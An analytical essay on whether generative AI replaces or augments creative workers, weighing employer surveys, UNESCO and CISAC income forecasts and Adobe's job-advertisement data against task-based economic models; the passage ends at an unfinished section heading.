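# Replacement, augmentation and the everyday division of labour in creative work with AI

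## The two words and the work they are applied to

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Since about 2022, designers, writers, illustrators, voice actors and others who make such things for a living have repeatedly faced the question of whether it will replace them or help them. These two outcomes are usually called replacement and augmentation. For work in general, most Americans lean towards replacement. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. In it, 71 per cent expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and only 5 per cent expected more.

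News about AI's effect on creative work is mixed. Almost half of UK illustrators say AI has taken work from them, according to an Association of Illustrators survey covered in Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). Adobe, which sells software to many of the same people, found "redistribution rather than replacement" in its own research, based partly on a six-month rise in job advertisements for creative professionals (*How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work*, 2026). Both findings can be true, because advertisements for designers with AI skills can increase while freelance illustrators lose commissions to image generators, and a count of advertisements doesn't include those losses.

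### Task, job and person

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as retouching a photograph or drafting a headline. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Many people in creative work are freelance and have a series of commissions rather than a job.

Automation, in careful usage, applies to tasks and means that AI carries out a step that no person does or checks. Replacement applies to people and their jobs, and means that someone loses paid work because AI, or another person using AI, now does it. Augmentation means that a person does a task with AI's help and remains responsible for the result.

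Defined this way, replacement and augmentation can result from the same use of AI. Suppose a copywriter drafts twice as fast with a chatbot, so the agency stops calling the freelancer who used to take the overflow. The chatbot has augmented the copywriter's work and replaced the freelancer's. Whether AI is augmenting or replacing copywriting therefore depends on whose work we consider.

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. It isn't a forecast of job losses, though people often read it as one. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, a study of pay and employment in artistic occupations, takes its exposure scores from an index that approximates the share of tasks a language model could plausibly perform or materially assist. The study describes the result as a ranking and "not an automation rate". An occupation can score high because AI could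 take over a task or because it could help a person do the task faster, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

The division of labour covers who does which part of the work and how people hand the parts over and fit them back together. The handing over and fitting together are easy to forget when the parts are set out in a list.

Everyday talk about AI blurs these terms, especially "replace". The headline of *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* (Foley, 2026) applies the word to jobs, but the summary beneath it speaks of the industry cutting things that AI can't replace, which sounds more like skills or kinds of work. *‘Not hiring’ entry-level talent* (Digiday, 2026), a trade-press report on an advertising event, quotes a warning that AI won't replace your job but someone with your experience who knows AI will. Taken literally, this means the job survives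 and only its occupant changes. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports 200,000 fewer US creative and media jobs since the release of ChatGPT. That figure counts jobs, and we can't tell from it alone which tasks AI took over or whether AI caused the decline.

An argument can depend on a shift from one sense to another. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, sorted speakers' reasoning into chains of cause and effect and grouped some of them under the question of whether AI removes tasks or replaces workers. A common chain in that group, from 17 speakers, was that AI automates routine tasks, which frees people for creative work and work that needs judgment, so jobs change but don't disappear. This moves from a premise about tasks to a conclusion about people, which follows only if employers want as many people for the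 remaining work as they wanted for the whole. Sometimes they will, but that depends on demand and budgets, which can't be determined from the list of tasks.

### Who does what in an advertising agency

Advertising supplies many of the examples in this debate, because a single campaign passes through the hands of several kinds of creative worker.

A client, say a supermarket chain, pays for the campaign. An account manager (in larger agencies an account director) looks after that client, takes the brief and passes on any complaints. A strategist studies the people the client hopes to reach and works out what the campaign should get across to them. The copywriter writes the words. The art director decides how the campaign will look, often working as a pair with the copywriter, and a creative director judges whether the result is good enough. A producer then gets it made on time and within budget,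 and brings in people the agency lacks, such as a photographer, an illustrator or a voice actor. Finally, the client approves or rejects it, sometimes after its lawyers have read every word.

People at an agency don't all want the same thing from a piece of work. Clarke and Joffe (2025) interviewed agency workers about generative AI, and a brand strategist told them that the strategist represents the consumer, the account person represents the client, and the team considers both views before deciding whether to present an idea. So a well-written headline can still fail because the strategist thinks shoppers won't believe it or the account person knows that the client hates jokes. A chatbot that writes forty headlines in a minute has done part of the copywriter's task, but someone still has to pick one and defend it to the others.

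The arrangement also makes some losses hard to see. If the art director generates a picture that the producer would once have commissioned, an outside illustrator loses the commission, but everyone on the agency's payroll keeps their job.

### Where the contrast came from

The hope that computers would extend people's abilities is much older than generative AI, and so is the worry that they would replace people. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results while the machine does the routine work in between. His evidence included a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: finding information, converting figures into comparable form, and plotting graphs or explaining to an assistant how to plot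 them. Licklider argued that machines could do most of this work better.

Licklider wrote that in some large computer systems, mechanical extension had given way to the "replacement of men", and the operators who remained were "there more to help than to be helped", doing whatever the engineers had failed to automate. He also expected human and computer contributions to blend so thoroughly in many operations that analysts would struggle to separate them, and this has since become harder.

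Augmentation got its name as a research programme two years later. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) defined the phrase as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His leading example was a creative professional, an "augmented architect" who sits at a screen three feet across and tries out a building on a hillside. A computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk", after the human job, redraws the view, looks things up in the handbook and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect is plainly better off, but it is harder to be sure about the people who used to draw the plans and do the sums.

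The modern form of the contrast owes a great deal to *The Turing Trap*, an essay by the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation, and Brynjolfsson argued that the ambition to imitate people had led the field in a bad direction. People remain indispensable when AI lets them do things they never could before, so they can insist on a share of the value. When AI instead copies what they already do, it becomes a substitute for them, they lose bargaining power, and wealth and political influence concentrate among the machines' owners. The trap is that those who have lost power then have no means of improving their position.

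Brynjolfsson's complaint was that three groups favour automation too much, not that automation is bad in itself. Researchers like copying human skills because a human who can do a task proves that it is possible. Business managers like swapping a machine into an existing task because they don't have to redesign the whole process, the gain is easy to measure, and labour is usually the largest item in the budget. Governments favour automation through taxes. Brynjolfsson compared two imaginary firms that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The firm without employees generates far less tax in total because there are no wages to tax. US law at the time also taxed long-held capital gains at a top rate of 20 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for wages.

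Brynjolfsson argues that society loses by this because doing old things more cheaply can create only so much value. If every job in ancient Greece had been automated, the Greeks would have had free pots and tunics but still no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then came from goods and services that nobody had before.

The essay carefully distinguishes tasks from jobs in one place. Brynjolfsson pointed out that AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist, but that the job includes twenty-six other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. A 2018 analysis by Brynjolfsson and two colleagues looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do everything. Because of its age, that finding is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. Even if it still held, an employer could manage with fewer radiologists long before a machine did all twenty-seven tasks.

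Elsewhere the essay doesn't keep the terms separate. It ends by contrasting AI that expands opportunity through augmentation with AI that "replaces humans through automation". "Automation" applies to tasks and "replaces" to people, but the phrase treats the second as a consequence of the first. The essay's main example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop where a less inventive company would have installed robot cashiers. But Amazon mostly extended the abilities of customers, and a bookseller whose shop closed would describe the change differently. Brynjolfsson concedes in an endnote that substitutes and complements, though clear enough in economic theory, can be "trickier in practice" to tell apart.

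The essay isn't about artists. Creative jobs became the test case because AI seemed likely to affect them first, when the conventional wisdom had put them last. In April 2022 the AI company OpenAI showed DALL·E 2, a system that makes and edits pictures from a written description. In his launch post, *DALL•E 2*, chief executive Sam Altman recalled that a decade earlier people had expected AI to affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and perhaps one day creative work. He wrote that it now looked set to go in "the opposite order". At a conference in October 2023, Altman said creativity had been easier for AI than people thought. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) counted him among those people, based on his remarks from 2014.

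Altman made both sides of the later argument in the same launch post. He wrote that DALL·E 2 would help artists and illustrators be more creative, but that it could also produce a "complete work" and that AI would make some jobs "not very relevant". He contrasted DALL·E 2 with Copilot, a coding assistant that was then very far from writing a full program.

That contrast no longer holds. By late 2026 AI systems write copy, make images and video, imitate voices, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many of them work as agents: a person sets a goal, and the system plans the steps, operates other software and keeps working for a long time, alone or with other agents. If someone looks only at the final result, most of the steps are automated in the strict sense, even though a person is responsible for the whole.

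### Three versions of the objection

Researchers who study how people get work done have made three objections to the contrast between replacing and augmenting. The first is that the two words have no settled meaning, so people who use them talk past each other. The second is that, even with good definitions, the words leave out how people decide what to give to AI, correct what comes back and make it acceptable to colleagues and clients. The third and most ambitious is that people who want to understand AI at work should stop asking "replace or augment?" and ask how the work is organised.

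Vagueness is the easiest fault to demonstrate. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), a reply to critics of Turing including Brynjolfsson, calls the distinction between automation and augmentation "conceptually vague" and short of empirical testing. Suppose an art director uses an image generator to make in an hour the sketches that used to take two days, then checks them and takes responsibility for them. By the definition given earlier, that is augmentation. By Brynjolfsson's, it leans towards automation, since the machine copies something people could already do. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which has rules for sorting tasks into "substitute", "augment", "both" or "unclear", would recognise augmentation here because the help reduces human labour on a real share of the task, as its rules require. If the art director instead spent the full two days and produced something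 nobody could have made before, Brynjolfsson would consider it augmentation at its best, but it wouldn't count under the Atlas's rule because no labour was saved. Still, people can fix vagueness by defining their terms, and a fall in illustrators' income would be real whether or not anyone had agreed on a word for it.

Clarke and Joffe write that the popular debate glosses over the everyday methods people rely on to make these tools work, a charge that needs evidence from inside workplaces. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) makes a similar point from a management perspective. It proposes that AI augments work only if the redesigned workflow produces lasting value, keeps people in meaningful control, makes clear who is accountable and how to recover from errors, and still lets workers learn and progress. This proposed definition came from workshop discussion, not measurement, but if it is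 right, nobody can tell whether a tool augments work by looking at the tool alone. The omitted work also matters to anyone who cares only about job numbers, because the hours people spend checking and correcting AI output determine how much labour the software saves.

*Participatory AI* (2025) has material for both omission and the wrong-question view. Its study of designers, based on 30 interviews and a trial of a prototype with pairs of designers, found that they negotiated the limits of augmentation while using the tool, whatever its makers had planned. In its education case, students helped define what counts as a good or bad output from the model, and the inquiry was no longer organised around whether the AI augmented or automated anything. This shows that people can learn from asking a different question, but not that the old one was mistaken, least of all for someone who lives on commissions.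 To establish that, a critic would have to argue that the question of who loses paid work is unanswerable, or that the answer wouldn't matter, and no description of a workplace could show either without data on jobs and pay.

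## How business and policy reports frame AI and creative jobs

Arguments about AI and creative jobs often start from a percentage in a report by a bank, an international body or a consultancy. Some of these organisations estimate how many tasks AI could do, others ask employers what they expect, and others forecast how much income creators will lose, so two figures that seem to disagree may measure different things.

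In 2023, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate about 26 per cent of the tasks in arts, design and media. This exposure estimate is now old. In *Reframing Automation*, a working paper for the UK's Institute for the Future of Work, Gilbert (2023) argued that estimates of this type assume that the technology can do the task properly, that firms will inevitably adopt it for that purpose, and that the main effect will be on the number of jobs. Gilbert objected that this neglects the quality of jobs, and that a firm's decisions about a tool can also affect neighbouring jobs.

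### What employers expect

For *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), the World Economic Forum surveyed employers on which roles they expected to grow, shrink or stay level in their own organisations over the next five years, and which trends were behind each change. Graphic designers came just outside the ten fastest-declining roles, though the 2023 edition had classed them as moderately growing. Employers attributed the expected decline to AI and information processing, and to wider digital access.

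The change of direction within two years is more informative than the exact rank, but it's still hard to say what will happen to the graphic designers themselves. "UI and UX designers", who work out how apps and websites look and respond, are among the ten fastest-growing roles in the same survey. A company could give its graphic designers some extra training and this new title, or it could dismiss them and hire other people. In either case, it would report one shrinking role and one growing role.

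The World Economic Forum calculated global totals by combining employers' expected changes with estimates of how many people hold each kind of job. It projected 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced ones by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. AI and information processing account for 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the displaced ones. The data cover 1.18 billion workers in roles for which enough employers responded, and the Forum warns against treating the results as comprehensive. The totals also refer to formal jobs, so they can miss lost freelance commissions.

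Employers in the same survey estimated that people did 47 per cent of tasks mainly by themselves, technology did 22 per cent, and people and technology together did 30 per cent. They expected each share to be about a third by 2030.

The share of tasks that people do alone is forecast to fall by nearly 15 percentage points. The World Economic Forum attributes about 82 per cent of this fall to automation, so roughly 12 points move to technology alone and only about 3 to collaboration between people and machines. The share of tasks they do together therefore hardly grows, although it reaches a third. The Forum recommends designing technology that complements people, but the employers it surveyed mostly expect automation.

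Shares also don't measure how much work there will be. If the number of tasks grew by a little over 40 per cent, people would do as many tasks by themselves in 2030 as in 2025, even if their share fell from 47 per cent to a third. The World Economic Forum makes this general point and concludes that any concern about people "running out of things to do" would be misplaced. I think this goes too far, because a calculation that leaves out the amount of work can't show that there will be enough of it.

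The category for shared work is also very wide. Suppose an art director generates forty pictures with AI, discards thirty-nine and spends the afternoon repairing the last one. An executive filling in the survey could reasonably say that technology mainly did this task or that the person and the technology did it together, and neither answer would show how long the repair took. "Mainly by technology" is therefore looser than strict automation, because a person may still be checking every result.

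### Where the 24 per cent came from

In February 2026 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published a global report on cultural policy. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* gave the report's estimates that by 2028 music creators could lose 24 per cent of their revenue and people in the audiovisual sector, mainly film and television, could lose 21 per cent.

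UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026) took these income figures from a 2024 study by CISAC and PMP Strategy, as its principal editor, Jordi Baltà Portolés, explained in an interview with Tsimitakis (2026), *We Need A Stronger Recognition Of Culture In International Frameworks*. CISAC is the international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, and PMP Strategy is the consulting firm it hired. The UN's announcement mentions neither. Readers of the announcement could easily assume that the figures came from the material UNESCO gathered itself, which consists of reports from 133 parties to its convention on cultural diversity and covers nearly 4,000 policies and measures.

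PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024) explains how it reached its estimates. For music, the consultants took the royalties that CISAC's member societies collected in 2023 and projected them to 2028 as if generative AI didn't exist. They then estimated how much of each kind of royalty AI-generated music would take.

| Source of royalties | 2028 forecast without AI | Share lost to AI | Amount lost |
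|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | €6.9bn | 30% | €2.0bn |
| Television and radio | €3.5bn | 22% | €0.7bn |
| Live and background music | €4.2bn | 21% | €0.8bn |
| CDs and video | €0.4bn | 21% | €0.1bn |
| Other | €0.7bn | Little or none | – |
| **Total** | **€15.8bn** | **24%** | **€3.8bn** |

The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The consultants assumed that audiences would still go to concerts to see a musician, so the loss in the "live and background" row comes from music that shops and restaurants play.

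The 24 per cent loss is the gap between two projections for 2028, not a fall from current earnings. Even with that loss, music creators would receive about €12.0 billion in 2028, slightly more than the €11.8 billion they received in 2023, although inflation would mean the money buys less.

Film and television creators get most of their income from fees, so PMP Strategy based its audiovisual estimate on production budgets, which it expected to grow from €209 billion to €229 billion. It estimated that AI would take between 15 and 20 per cent of what directors and screenwriters earn from those budgets, and 56 per cent of what translators earn from dubbing and subtitles outside the royalty system. Adding a small loss of royalties brings the total loss to €4.5 billion, or 21 per cent. The forecast without AI grows by only about a tenth over the five years, so if creators' share of budgets would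 otherwise stay the same, a 21 per cent loss would leave their total income about 13 per cent below its 2023 level. That is a larger fall from 2023 than UNESCO's other figure implies, although the other percentage is higher.

The results depend on the estimated loss rates, which are judgements. PMP Strategy based them on interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts. It interviewed about fifty people, and the largest group came from the collecting societies. The societies know a great deal about where royalties come from, but they also had a reason to prefer a high estimate, because CISAC was using the study to press lawmakers for stronger protection. The estimates could also be too low. In 2024 the consultants thought AI couldn't yet produce good audiovisual work from start to finish, and they predicted that fully generated material would make up just 2 per cent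 of subscription video revenue in 2028. Video generators have improved a great deal since the study was done.

The study also treats AI assistance differently in music than in film and television. PMP Strategy separates works that AI generates almost entirely from works that an "augmented artist" makes with its assistance, and acknowledges a grey area between them. In music, only the almost entirely generated works count towards creators' losses. In film and television, the consultants also count budget cuts that result from assistance. They expect screenwriting tools to support writers while encouraging producers to spend less on scripts. The 21 per cent loss therefore includes smaller fees for screenwriters who use AI, while the 24 per cent loss excludes smaller fees for composers who use it. Both figures measure losses in euros, not the number of people who would lose work.

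People made stronger claims as they passed the figures on. PMP Strategy described revenue as "at risk" compared with a situation without generative AI. *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI*, the copy of the press release published by the German collecting society GEMA, described this revenue as a large share of creators' "current income", which is wrong for music. Tsimitakis asked Baltà Portolés about the finding that there "will be" losses, and the editor's answer went back to "could" and "at risk".

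According to GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* (2025), royalties across music, audiovisual work, drama, literature and visual art rose by 6.6 per cent in 2024, to a record €13.97 billion. This early figure is compatible with the study's forecast, which puts the largest losses at the end of the period and allows for growth in music royalties before then. Payments to composers of background music could also have fallen even as the total rose.

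### Adobe's evidence for redistribution

Adobe's June 2026 report looks at what happens inside creative projects, instead of telling a story in which AI either displaces creative professionals or expands what they can do. It concludes that work is moving from making first versions towards choosing, directing, dealing with clients and taking responsibility for the result. Of the reports, it comes closest to the questions that workplace researchers ask. The evidence on jobs is much weaker than the evidence on tasks.

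The jobs evidence is an 8 per cent rise in US advertisements for creative professionals, from roughly 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. For September, Adobe drew on about 28,000 advertisements from the job site Indeed and from Behance and Dribbble, where designers show their portfolios. Indeed then changed its policy, so for April the researchers used about 25,000 advertisements from Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company. The rise of about 800 advertisements is small enough that the change of supplier could explain all of it, since suppliers may search different sites, remove duplicates differently and classify different jobs as creative. Hiring also varies with the time of year, and counts from one September and one April can't distinguish a seasonal change from a trend.

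Adobe describes its method openly and acknowledges that advertisements aren't hires. But the first of its key findings still begins "Creative hiring is up".

If both counts are right, around four-fifths of the apparent growth was in jobs that required AI skills. The share of advertisements that asked for these skills rose from 10 to 15 per cent, or from about 1,050 advertisements to about 1,700. Advertisements that didn't ask for them rose only from about 9,450 to 9,600, so a designer who doesn't use AI would have found almost no more openings than six months before. Larger employers were more than twice as likely as small businesses to require AI skills, at 18 per cent against 8.

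The survey of tasks is more useful. In April 2026 Adobe questioned 1,433 people in the US and the UK without revealing which company was asking. Only 606 were creative professionals, and the rest were "creators", a group that includes hobbyists. AI use was most common in brainstorming and finishing. Among US photography professionals, 57.6 per cent made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting backgrounds, but only 8.1 per cent used AI to set up cameras and lights. Fewer than a quarter of US creative professionals used generative AI in reviews with collaborators.

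Adobe infers from this that the tasks in the middle, such as selection and client communication, have expanded. It acknowledges that it did not measure how people's time changed. For example, a designer might have spent ten hours on sketches and finishing and five on choosing images and talking to the client. If AI cuts the ten hours to four, choosing and talking grow from a third of the job to more than half, but still take five hours. Judgement then makes up more of the work, but there are six fewer hours of paid work unless clients order more.

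Adobe also interviewed creative workers, some of whom described clients' rules on AI. One art director could use AI to generate people in storyboards and mock-ups but not in final advertisements. Another worked for a company that allowed AI in final work only if the developer had trained the model ethically and it didn't infringe copyright. The same generated picture can therefore be acceptable while the team is discussing ideas but forbidden in the published advertisement. Somebody has to know the rule, keep track of where each picture came from and arrange a replacement before the deadline. A survey of whether a person or a machine does each task would miss this work.

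Clients were also shortening deadlines. A film director and producer described having two or three days to prepare a pitch, including time to understand the company and its earlier campaigns. One creative director's team used AI to test whether its ideas were original, which the employers' survey has no category for. The team thinks of ideas, gives the brief to an AI system, and starts again if the system comes up with any of the same ones, so AI adds to its work.

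But the interviews also contain clear evidence of replacement. Several people told Adobe that they were making fewer social media pieces because some clients now generated these themselves and were content with acceptable rather than excellent results. The report treats this as a change in what clients value, but the people who used to make the posts have lost paid work.

Adobe also estimates that about twelve million Americans are training to become creative professionals, roughly three times the number of existing professionals and creative students combined. The figure is rough because Adobe extrapolated it from a survey screening question. More than three-quarters of these entrants consider AI very or extremely important to their future careers, and Adobe suggests that they may outcompete people who learned to use it later. That would also be a form of replacement, even if the total number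 of designers stayed the same.

Creative professionals seem to see both benefits and risks in AI. In the US, 85.6 per cent were positive about it on balance, yet 46.2 per cent were likely to call it a threat to their profession, as were 51.2 per cent in the UK. People can like a tool and still worry about its effect on fees. UNESCO reports that a much higher share, 79 per cent of cultural professionals, see AI as a threat to their livelihoods, but the question and the group surveyed were different.

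Adobe's creative software now includes AI tools, so the company benefits from a finding that creative jobs survive and increasingly require AI. The 8 per cent figure is therefore worth checking against a single, consistent source of advertisements over several years. Adobe's interest doesn't justify dismissing the survey or the interviews, which include unflattering material.

### Six types instead of two

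Gilbert replaces the two-way contrast with a more systematic model of six types of change: displacement, creation, augmentation, intensification, telepresence and matching. She calls all six "automation", so in her paper the word covers far more than steps that no person does or checks.

Displacement means that technology takes over tasks and so reduces demand for a whole job, as when software replaces people who transcribe recordings. Creation means that new jobs appear. The last three types cover how hard people work, where they work and how they find work. These can change a great deal even for someone who is still employed and doing much the same tasks.

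The most useful distinction for creative work is between two kinds of augmentation. In what Gilbert calls high-discretion augmentation, people control the technology and use it to do their work better. One of her examples is an architect who models several designs for a building. In low-discretion augmentation, the firm uses technology to reduce the skill and judgement that a job needs. Taxi drivers who follow a platform's route instructions no longer need to know the city so well, so employers can hire from a larger group of people and pay them less.

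Most surveys would group together two different kinds of illustration work. In one, an illustrator uses an image generator to try out twenty compositions before painting the one that works. In the other, an illustrator receives a generated picture from the client and gets a small fee to correct the fingers. Both are augmentation, but only the first illustrator decides what the picture should be.

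Gilbert also draws on research into how professionals defend their position when technology changes their work. They negotiate over what counts as their own contribution, and some do this better than others. An exposure index can't include this ability, so two workers with the same score could end up with different jobs and pay, partly because one can explain to an employer what the machine didn't do.

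A drawback of the model is that its types can overlap, and a single project might involve three of them. Gilbert presents it as a way of thinking about risk and doesn't use it to estimate how many people each type affects. To make that estimate, a researcher would have to decide how much judgement a job must lose before its augmentation counts as low-discretion, and then find out whether each job had lost that much.

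### Why the reports need simple categories

This difficulty is also the best defence of the simpler reports. A government deciding how much to spend on retraining, or whether AI companies should pay for the works they train on, needs some idea of the total, which it can't get by adding up interviews. It needs categories that executives in insurance and publishing will understand in roughly the same way, and "mainly people, mainly machines or both" probably meets that standard better than six types would.

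A rough total can be good enough for some decisions. CISAC proposed basing payments to creators on the study's estimate that AI companies' revenue from music and audiovisual services will reach €9 billion a year by 2028. If the true figure were €6 billion or €12 billion, the payments would change, but the case for having a payment scheme would be much the same.

Simple categories also make it possible to repeat a question. The World Economic Forum could show that employers had changed their minds about graphic designers because it had asked about them before. That result matters even if the employers are wrong about 2030, because a company that expects to need fewer designers may stop training them now. Publishing a forecast can also make it more likely to come true, since, as Gilbert argues, ideas about what technology will do influence how firms choose to use it.

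Still, the need for totals doesn't explain everything the reports leave out. Employers could estimate how many hours their staff spend checking and correcting AI output, and their accounts already record what they pay freelancers. Both would be as easy to add up as jobs.

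## What economic models say about automating and augmenting

Exposure scores are based on what economists call the task model, in which a firm gives each task in a job to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. In the standard version, the tasks are independent, so an agency uses software to retouch photographs if that costs less than having a person do it, no matter who writes the headline.

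Gans (2026), in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, explains how the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used this model to separate technology's effects on workers. Machines take over some tasks, new tasks appear that people do better than machines, and customers may buy more of a product once it becomes cheaper. One technology can have all of these effects, so even the standard model allows for more than a choice between replacing and augmenting workers.

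Gans starts from a remark made in May 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic: if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the other 10 per cent. Suppose AI takes over 36 of the 40 hours a designer spends on a campaign. The agency will still need all its designers only if clients order ten times as many campaigns or the remaining four hours of work expand.

It also matters which tasks AI takes over. Gans summarises work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the more expert or the less expert part of an occupation. If AI resizes advertisements for different screens, the design work that remains is harder on average and fewer people qualify for it, so pay can rise while employment falls. If AI does the drawing, people who can't draw can enter the occupation, so employment can rise while pay falls.

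### One worker's automation, another's augmentation

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) question Brynjolfsson's warning that people will lose their bargaining power if AI is built to copy them. They argue that automating one worker's task can augment another worker, so engineers' intentions don't reliably predict who benefits.

Their model adapts an earlier one by Acemoglu. A firm needs two tasks, and its output is the smaller of the two task outputs:

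Y = min(y₁, y₂)

Suppose the tasks are drawing pictures and laying out pages for an illustrated book. Six drawings and four layouts make only four finished pages.

Suppose three workers have two hours each. One is a specialist who can draw. The other two are generalists who can lay out pages but draw too slowly for a firm to hire them as illustrators. Each of the three could earn 0.35 an hour elsewhere, or 0.7 for the two hours, and a finished page is worth 1. In two hours, the specialist can make one drawing and one layout, which together make one page. The specialist's pay is therefore between 0.7, the amount available elsewhere, and 1, the value of the page. The generalists work elsewhere for 0.7 each.

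The specialist could spend both hours drawing while a generalist did the layouts. But dividing the work between them reduces output by a fifth, so they would finish 1.6 pages instead of 2. After paying each of them 0.7, the firm would have 0.2 left, compared with 0.3 if it hired the specialist alone.

Then an AI system appears that makes drawings for 0.5 each. Any worker can now spend both hours on layouts. The coordination loss still applies, so the worker produces 1.6 pages. The drawings cost 0.8, which leaves up to 0.8 for the worker. This limit is the same for everyone because the ability to draw no longer matters. The specialist, who earned up to 1, now earns up to 0.8, while each generalist's earnings rise from 0.7 to as much as 0.8.

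Nobody in this example is out of work, but the specialist earns less because a rare skill has become common. Neither "replacement" nor "augmentation" describes this loss well.

Agrawal and colleagues emphasise that total pay in the industry rises, in this example from at most 1 to as much as 2.4. Most of that increase comes from two people who moved in from other work, where they already earned 1.4 between them. If the specialist was earning the full 1 before, the three workers' combined income stays at 2.4, and AI has only shifted 0.2 from the specialist to the generalists. Combined income would rise if more generalists moved in, by up to 0.1 for each.

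The result also depends on the price of AI. If a drawing cost less than 0.375, even the specialist could end up better off. At about 0.56, no worker could earn more than the 0.7 available elsewhere, and the AI company would take the whole gain. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to do this. They also show that AI can reduce a specialist's pay even if no firm adopts it, because firms can use the possibility of adopting it in negotiations. For example, an illustrator could end up with a lower fee because the client had the option of using an image generator instead.

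If there are no generalists, the specialist's pay falls and nobody else gains. That is the trap Brynjolfsson described.

The paper's examples include London taxi drivers, who used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill and drivers' wages fell, but far more people could then drive for a living. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. These are headcounts, so they don't show the newcomers' hours or earnings. Another example is a British landscaper who wrote poorly. His mentor used OpenAI's technology to turn one of his messages into a proper email to a customer. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that people who write for a living will face more competition and their wages may fall.

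Augmentation can also hurt workers. Personal computers came partly out of Engelbart's project of extending human abilities, but they helped educated workers most and displaced many people who did routine clerical work, which increased inequality.

### Whether the overall direction still matters

Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu could accept all of this and still worry about where the technology is heading. The generalists gain only because AI draws pictures but doesn't lay out pages. If a later system did both cheaply, firms would no longer need the generalists. So a tool that helps most workers can be one of a series that leaves nearly all of them with less bargaining power.

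Acemoglu gives teaching as an example. Developers can build software that marks essays and replaces other parts of a teacher's work. They could also build software that helps teachers adapt lessons to each student, which would create new tasks for teachers and increase demand for them. Both kinds of software might be profitable, and the choice between them affects how many teachers schools want.

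*Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. According to the Hamilton Project, the economic policy programme that published the essay, Acemoglu sorted technologies into five types at an event: labour-augmenting, capital-augmenting, automating, expertise-levelling and new task-creating. Only the last type is unambiguously good for workers, and Acemoglu warned that AI isn't heading in that direction. The drawing system in the earlier example levels expertise, which helps two workers and harms one.

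In a working paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the same three economists blame poor incentives for firms and developers, the tendency to continue along an established path, and a "pervasive pro-automation ideology". Their proposals include changes to taxes, competition policy and the protection of workers' expertise.

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans replied that the paper hadn't made clear what pro-worker AI is. The definition does leave out whose skills should become more valuable. But a government can influence the total amount of automation without classifying every tool. Removing a tax advantage for machines would discourage some automation, even if nobody could say in advance which tools were pro-worker.

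Agrawal and colleagues also favour a direction, suggesting that engineers identify skills that bring in outsized incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from them. This makes more sense for a surgeon's skill in diagnosis than for much creative work, where a skill can be rare without being well paid. Automating illustration may give many people cheap pictures, but it will do little to reduce inequality if the illustrators weren't highly paid.

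### When one task affects the value of another

Many economists now doubt that a list of independent tasks is enough to describe a job. One of the big questions listed in Autor's March 2026 lecture, *LAIbor Economics*, is whether AI research needs "a richer notion of jobs".

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assume that a worker's output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the rest. The title refers to the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, writes that nobody wants "a drummer who is mostly on the beat".

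The worker in this model has a fixed amount of time, so a machine that takes over one task leaves more time for the others. Suppose a designer has six hours for three tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the quality of the whole is the three multiplied together. Two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine does one task at quality 1, the designer can spend three hours on each of the other two, and the result rises to 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, even though the machine does its task only half as well as the designer did.

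Using the same machine for a second task would lower the result to 1 × 1 × 6 = 6. Whether a task is worth automating therefore depends on what else the firm has automated, which a task-by-task score doesn't measure. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks complement each other in this way, and that a worker's income can rise after partial automation.

In the example, this protection ends once machines do every task at a quality above 6. The designer can't match that even by spending a full day on a single task, so there is no reason to keep the designer. Multiplication also assumes that customers care about quality throughout. Some clients in Adobe's interviews were happy with merely acceptable social media posts, and the designer's extra attention may be worth very little to them.

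### Jobs as bundles

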